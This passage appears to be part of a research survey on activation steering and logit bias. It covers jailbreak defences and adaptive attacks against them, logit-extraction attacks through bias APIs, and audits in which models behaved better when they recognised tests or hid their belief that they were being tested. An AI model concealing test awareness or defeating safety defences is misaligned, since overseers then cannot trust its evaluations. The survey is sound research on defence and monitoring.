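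The evaluation used seven published kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful questions, with GPT-4o judging whether the model resisted. It compared AlphaSteer with adding a fixed refusal vector to every prompt:

| Model and method | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe XSTest questions answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed vector | 100.0% | 4.0% | 65% |
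| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no steering | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed vector | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no steering | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fixed vector | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79% |

The fixed vector stopped nearly every attack, but made the models almost useless. AlphaSteer stopped most attacks with little loss on these benchmarks. Its weakest result was against requests written in cipher, where it stopped 63 percent of attacks on Llama.

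Later tests by other researchers were less favourable to AlphaSteer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* reports that its own method balanced control and MMLU accuracy better than AlphaSteer on three models, with the largest gap on Qwen2.5-7B.

*PatchBench* tests for the kind of mistake in the example above, where a harmless prompt is close to a harmful one. For each model, it starts from 50 requests that the model answered harmfully. A language model then writes 19 harmful variations of each request, five harmless prompts with the same structure, and five harmless prompts that reuse its alarming words. A good defence should refuse the harmful variations and answer the harmless prompts.

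The study applied this test to AlphaSteer and three other steering defences on four models. It found severe over-refusal of the harmless neighbours in cases where MMLU scores hardly changed. General benchmarks contain few prompts near the boundary, so they can miss this problem.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Testing with a fixed set of jailbreaks gives only a minimum estimate of the risk, because a determined attacker would look for prompts that work on the steered model. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker as one with full knowledge of the defence, including its steering vectors and their strengths. AlphaSteer's main tests don't include such an attacker.

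Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues that a defence can't stop an attack that makes a hidden state look harmless if it decides whether to act by comparing that state with harmless ones. This is true almost by definition, and the practical question is how hard such attacks are to find. Mitra's experiments don't answer it, because errors in the evaluation code left the results unsupported, according to a note added in November 2026.

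Tran and colleagues did include an adaptive attack in their tests of BarrierSteer, which corrects a hidden state whenever a small neural network scores it as unsafe. They trained the safety networks on replies to 320 harmful requests in nine kinds of attack, then tested the method on 80 new requests with the same nine kinds. The adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that defeat the defended model, was not part of the training. These are the results without and with BarrierSteer:

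| Model | Success of familiar attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Safe XSTest questions refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

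BarrierSteer nearly eliminated the familiar attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. A developer who tested only the familiar attacks would have measured a success rate of zero.

Even the 53 percent may be too favourable, because it has a standard deviation of 23 points across runs and was the lowest result among seven steering strengths. At the other six, the adaptive attack succeeded 64 to 73 percent of the time, about as often as without any defence. Tran and colleagues say these results used a steering strength of 0.01, but for every model except Qwen, the results match those they list for 0.1. The choice of strength also matters for Ministral, since the adaptive attack on that model succeeded 61 percent of the time at 0.01.

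Stronger steering can block more attacks while making the model less useful. At a strength of 0.2, the adaptive attack's success rate on Ministral fell to 11 percent, but the model refused 68 percent of the safe XSTest questions and its GSM8K accuracy fell to 10 percent.

The loss in mathematics on Qwen2 1.5B seems to have a cause other than BarrierSteer's corrections. Accuracy was also 13 percent at a tenth of the strength, and fell to between 12 and 13 percent with three other steering methods. Something in how the software applied steering to this model may have caused the drop.

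When Tran and colleagues used their safety networks only to turn a fixed steering edit on or off, they blocked far fewer attacks than with the full method. The method therefore had to suit the correction to the unsafe state as well as recognise that state. A prompt could sometimes work as well as steering. On Llama 2, a written reminder to behave responsibly cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 72 to 2 percent, but it raised refusals of safe questions from 42 to 68 percent.

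### The missing tests of fixed logit biases

None of these studies tests whether a fixed logit bias can accidentally weaken refusals or serve as a defence. The closest evidence comes from Skapars and Manino, who tried to bring out harmful behaviour with such a bias. It had no clear effect according to the stronger of their two judges. They biased the model towards words related to the behaviour, so their result is weak evidence about a bias added for tone or style.

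A bias that makes a chatbot sound less apologetic might also weaken its refusals. Refusals tend to begin with a few familiar words, which is why Li and Kasneci could estimate refusal from a handful of tokens, and the bias might lower the scores of those same words. Suppose it reduces the logit of a refusal's opening token by 1. If a plain harmful request has a 99.9 percent chance of getting that opening, the chance falls only to 99.7 percent. If a jailbreak has already reduced the chance to 60 percent, the bias lowers it to 36 percent. As with the trait vectors, a test with plain requests would miss almost all of the effect.

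A fixed bias towards refusal words would have the same problem as a fixed refusal vector when used as a defence. A bias of 5 would raise the chance of a refusal from 10 to 94 percent for a successful jailbreak, but also from 0.1 to 13 percent for a harmless question. Goyal and Daumé III's procedure would work just as well for logit biases, since it requires only the model's replies with and without the edit.

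## Use in public interfaces, model audits and AI laboratories

Some companies let developers set a logit bias through a public interface. Steering is mostly used in research and in tests that AI companies run on their own models. Records of this use are evidence that a method is practical and has been adopted, but seldom that it was better than the alternatives, because companies that ship a setting or audit a model rarely publish comparisons.

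### Logit bias in public interfaces

At the end of 2026, OpenAI's logit-bias setting is still part of the Chat Completions interface, but OpenAI recommends the Responses interface for new projects.

OpenAI's help page gives modest examples of logit bias. In one, a developer gives "pot" a bias of −100, with and without a leading space, and the model may then recommend a saucepan for making soup. In another, a bias of 5 encourages the word "microwave", and the page advises trying a smaller value if the model repeats the word too often. Developers have to identify each token by a number that depends on the model, so a list of biases made for one model may not work on its successor.

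vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, which run open-weight models, also accept token biases, and Cohen and colleagues cite documentation for similar controls in other serving programs and hosted interfaces. Developers' use of these controls is less well documented. Latitude included word bans for players in a real product, while Cohen and colleagues' learned bias for the whole vocabulary is still a proposal.

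### What the setting can reveal

A provider that keeps its model's logits secret may still reveal them indirectly by accepting biases. If a token needs a bias of about 3 to overtake the model's first choice, its logit must have been about 3 lower. Enough of these differences also provide information about the output head, which produces the logits. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this kind of access to recover the length of the hidden states in some of OpenAI's commercial models. For the smaller models, they also recovered the output head itself, up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

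Those attacks could recover only the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed in October that this shared number can leak too. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between storable values widen as the numbers grow. The sum of a logit and a bias can therefore be rounded differently depending on the size of the original logit, and this sometimes changes which token scores highest.

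Chen and Gong needed at most 52 single-token replies to recover two logits exactly, under some assumptions about the arithmetic. An adaptive version of the method worked on all 128 test inputs in each of the three serving programs. They also reconstructed the whole output head of a small model, up to a change of coordinates. That output head had only 32,768 numbers, while the one in Llama 3.1 8B has more than 500 million. The method also requires the model's scores to stay the same when a user repeats a prompt, and they may not on a busy commercial service.

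Chen and Gong propose a simple defence: subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding the biases. In their controlled tests, this hid the missing number without changing the model's choice of tokens. It doesn't hide the differences between logits, which the older attacks used.

Restrictions meant to stop such attacks can also affect ordinary developers. Cohen and colleagues' method needs the probability of each token the model chooses, so it won't work through an interface that accepts biases but returns only text.

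### Why few products offer steering

The blogger Sean Goedecke gives two reasons why chatbots don't come with a steering panel. The companies that could build one can train the behaviour into the model instead, and their customers can't steer because they have no access to the activations. He therefore calls steering a "middle class" idea.

This explanation is plausible for commercial models, but it doesn't apply to people who run open-weight models themselves. EasySteer already lets them serve steered models to many users at once. If steering remains uncommon among them too, it may be because prompting is easier and often works as well.

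### Steering inside AI laboratories

The best-known public demonstration of steering is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic made available for about a day in May 2024. Researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held this feature at a high value, the chatbot brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question and sometimes claimed to be the bridge. This showed that steering could work on a large commercial model, but it also made the model much less useful. The demonstration didn't compare steering with a prompt asking for the same character.

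Anthropic later put steering to more practical use in testing models before release. A model that recognises a test may behave better because of it, which makes the result hard to trust. For its system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to being tested and repeated some of its alignment tests. The model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of them, which suggests that recognising the tests accounted for part of its good behaviour.

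A logit bias would be a poor substitute here. Lowering the scores of words such as "test" and "evaluation" might stop the model from voicing its suspicion, but the suspicion could remain and still affect what it does. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The audit used a tool from Anthropic that translates activations into text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One model writes a description of an activation, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

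Researchers can use steering to test whether a representation causes a behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a small example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered 129 two-option questions perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when the user first announced a harmful purpose. The researchers traced this to a refusal feature that drew attention away from the correct option. Steering against that one feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

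If the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters, a fixed logit bias couldn't have produced this result, because raising the score of "A" helps only when A is correct. The result is good evidence that the feature contributes to the behaviour in this setting. It is weaker evidence about what the feature represents in general, because Hewitt showed that one vector can produce different behaviours at different strengths. The same caution applies to suppressing "evaluation awareness", since the vector may change something else that also affects the tests.

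Anthropic has since made practical safety work a higher priority for its interpretability team. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives several reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems. Investigations into recent misbehaviour also often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors read activations without changing them, so their adoption provides little evidence about steering.

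Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Researchers can audit other organisations' open-weight models in the same way. BLOOM-WILT uses edits at the output to bring out harmful behaviour, while Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steer with individual neurons. They call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds more of its fixed vector the more active it is. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These experiments used models with behaviours that researchers had planted or already knew about, so they show that such audits are feasible but don't measure how often they would succeed on an unfamiliar model.

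### When GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen

One way to build steering into a model's weights is to change the vectors that its neurons add. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba.

In its thinking mode, Qwen reasons at length before answering, but it tends to repeat the same few lines until it reaches the token limit. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked Astra to make Qwen better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed about 131,000 of Qwen's roughly 870 million weights. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, and the share of replies that reached the 32,768-token limit fell from 93 to 33 percent.

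Takehi and colleagues presented this as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write weights. Matthew Honnibal objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (2026) that Astra had used more than the raw numbers. It wrote Python programs and could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of text or practice problems, much as a human engineer would.

The logs, which Takehi and colleagues released, support this description. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used them to reconstruct what Astra did:

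1. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version of the same reasoning that went in circles.
2. It subtracted the average hidden state on the productive texts from the average on the looping ones and scaled the result to length 1. This difference of means, u, is the looping direction.
3. It chose two feedforward parts, in layers 15 and 19, and 64 neurons in each that pushed hardest along u on looping text.
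4. It reversed and amplified that push.

If wⱼ is the vector that neuron j adds, the edit replaces it with:

w'ⱼ = wⱼ − 6 · (u · wⱼ) · u

Subtracting the component along u once would remove it, so subtracting it six times turns a push of 1 towards looping into a push of 5 away from looping.

### Why the edit is a form of steering

In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California San Diego argue that this is activation steering in another form. The algebra is short. A feedforward part adds up the vectors of all its neurons, each multiplied by the neuron's activation aⱼ. After the edit, the total is:

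new output = old output + s · u

s = −6 · Σ aⱼ · (u · wⱼ)

The sum covers the 64 edited neurons. The direction u never changes, while the strength s depends on how active those neurons are at each token. Adding s · u to the unedited model as it runs would give the same result, apart from rounding.

Suppose u is (0, 1) and an edit changes a neuron's vector from (1, 0.5) to (1, −2.5). When the neuron's activation is 2, it used to add (2, 1) and now adds (2, −5), a change of −6 along u. When the activation is 0, the neuron adds nothing before or after the edit. The edit therefore has its largest effect when the neuron would have contributed most to looping.

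This differs from contrastive activation addition, which uses fixed vectors, and is closer to methods such as Prompt Steering Replacement, which calculate a strength for each token. *Steer2Edit* had already stored steering in the weights by converting steering vectors into weight edits of this form. An edited model has the advantage of needing no steering software while it runs.

Wang and colleagues also used the equivalence to make the edit more effective, by keeping the direction u but training the vector that sets the strength. They found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real replies.

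Barry calculated the strength by linear programming, which finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints. The constraints required a strong push away from u on looping tokens and almost none on productive ones. Each calculation took about a minute, whereas Astra had spent around eight hours choosing the neurons and the strength by trial and error.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
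|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's replies | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

Barry's last two rows support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the invented texts gave a better direction for mathematics, but the difference was only about 4 points, and there was none on instruction following.

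In Astra's own trials on practice problems, removing the looping direction from every neuron in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9 to 33 percent. Removing a random direction gave 12.5 percent, so the choice of direction mattered. Astra failed to improve the mathematics of a small Gemma model, which rarely loops and so had no similar obstacle to remove.

### Whether the strength needs to vary

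In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) found that fixed vectors could prevent much of a model's looping, without an edit that responds to the text. Syed used gradients to find the weights that most affected whether Qwen finished its reasoning, then trained only those weights on Qwen's own correct answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, changing 140 weights raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 15.4 to 39.0 percent.

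Many of the chosen weights multiplied activations that hardly varied from token to token. If an activation is always about 2, raising its weight by 0.1 adds about 0.2 at every token, which is the same as adding a constant. Qwen's layers have no constant terms, so training produced weight changes that imitated them. To test this, Syed trained an edit confined to four such activations, then replaced it with three fixed vectors, one in each of the first three layers. On 96 problems, the vectors scored 45.8 percent, compared with 42.7 percent for the weight edit and 11.5 percent for the original model. With so few problems, the difference between the vectors and the weight edit means little. The model finished 57 replies with the vectors and 69 with the weight edit.

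Syed then compared the edits under the settings that Takehi and colleagues had used, counting only finished, correct answers:

| Edit | Accuracy | Reached the token limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Syed's, 1,398 weights | 45.7% | 11.5% | 6,861 |
| Astra's plus Syed's larger edit at half strength | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

Astra's edit was more accurate only when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7 percent and Syed's scored 39.5 percent. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning itself, while the near-constant push makes the model stop when it is done. The combined score may be slightly too high, because Syed tried three strengths on the test problems and half strength scored best. But quarter strength also scored well, at 59.8 percent.

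### Could a logit bias have stopped the loops?

These tests already used one kind of logit bias, a presence penalty of 1.5, which subtracts 1.5 from the logit of every token that has appeared so far. The original Qwen still reached the limit in 93 percent of its replies. After thousands of tokens, most of the tokens needed for the reply have already appeared, so the penalty lowers their logits equally and does little to discourage a loop.

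A bias towards the token that ends the reasoning might do better. On looping text, this token's log-probability averaged −26.9, but it rose to about −8 at the most likely point in a typical reply. A bias of 8 would give the token roughly even odds at that point and leave its probability negligible at most others. But the model might then stop before it had worked out the answer. Syed's edit lowered the token's average log-probability on looping text to −29.7, so it didn't simply favour the token. When the edited model did finish, the original model would usually have stopped at the same place, so the edit seems to work by helping the model reach a natural end. Syed tested only edits to weights and hidden states, so the simpler bias remains an obvious comparison to make.

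A simpler remedy is to switch the thinking mode off. With it off, the original Qwen scored 41.0 percent on MATH-500, not far below the 48.1 percent that Takehi and colleagues reported for Astra's edit. The gap was wider on GSM8K, where Qwen scored 55.5 percent without thinking and Barry measured 68.2 percent for the edited model. The test settings differed, but most of the improvement on MATH-500 seems to come from repairing a mode that a user could have turned off.
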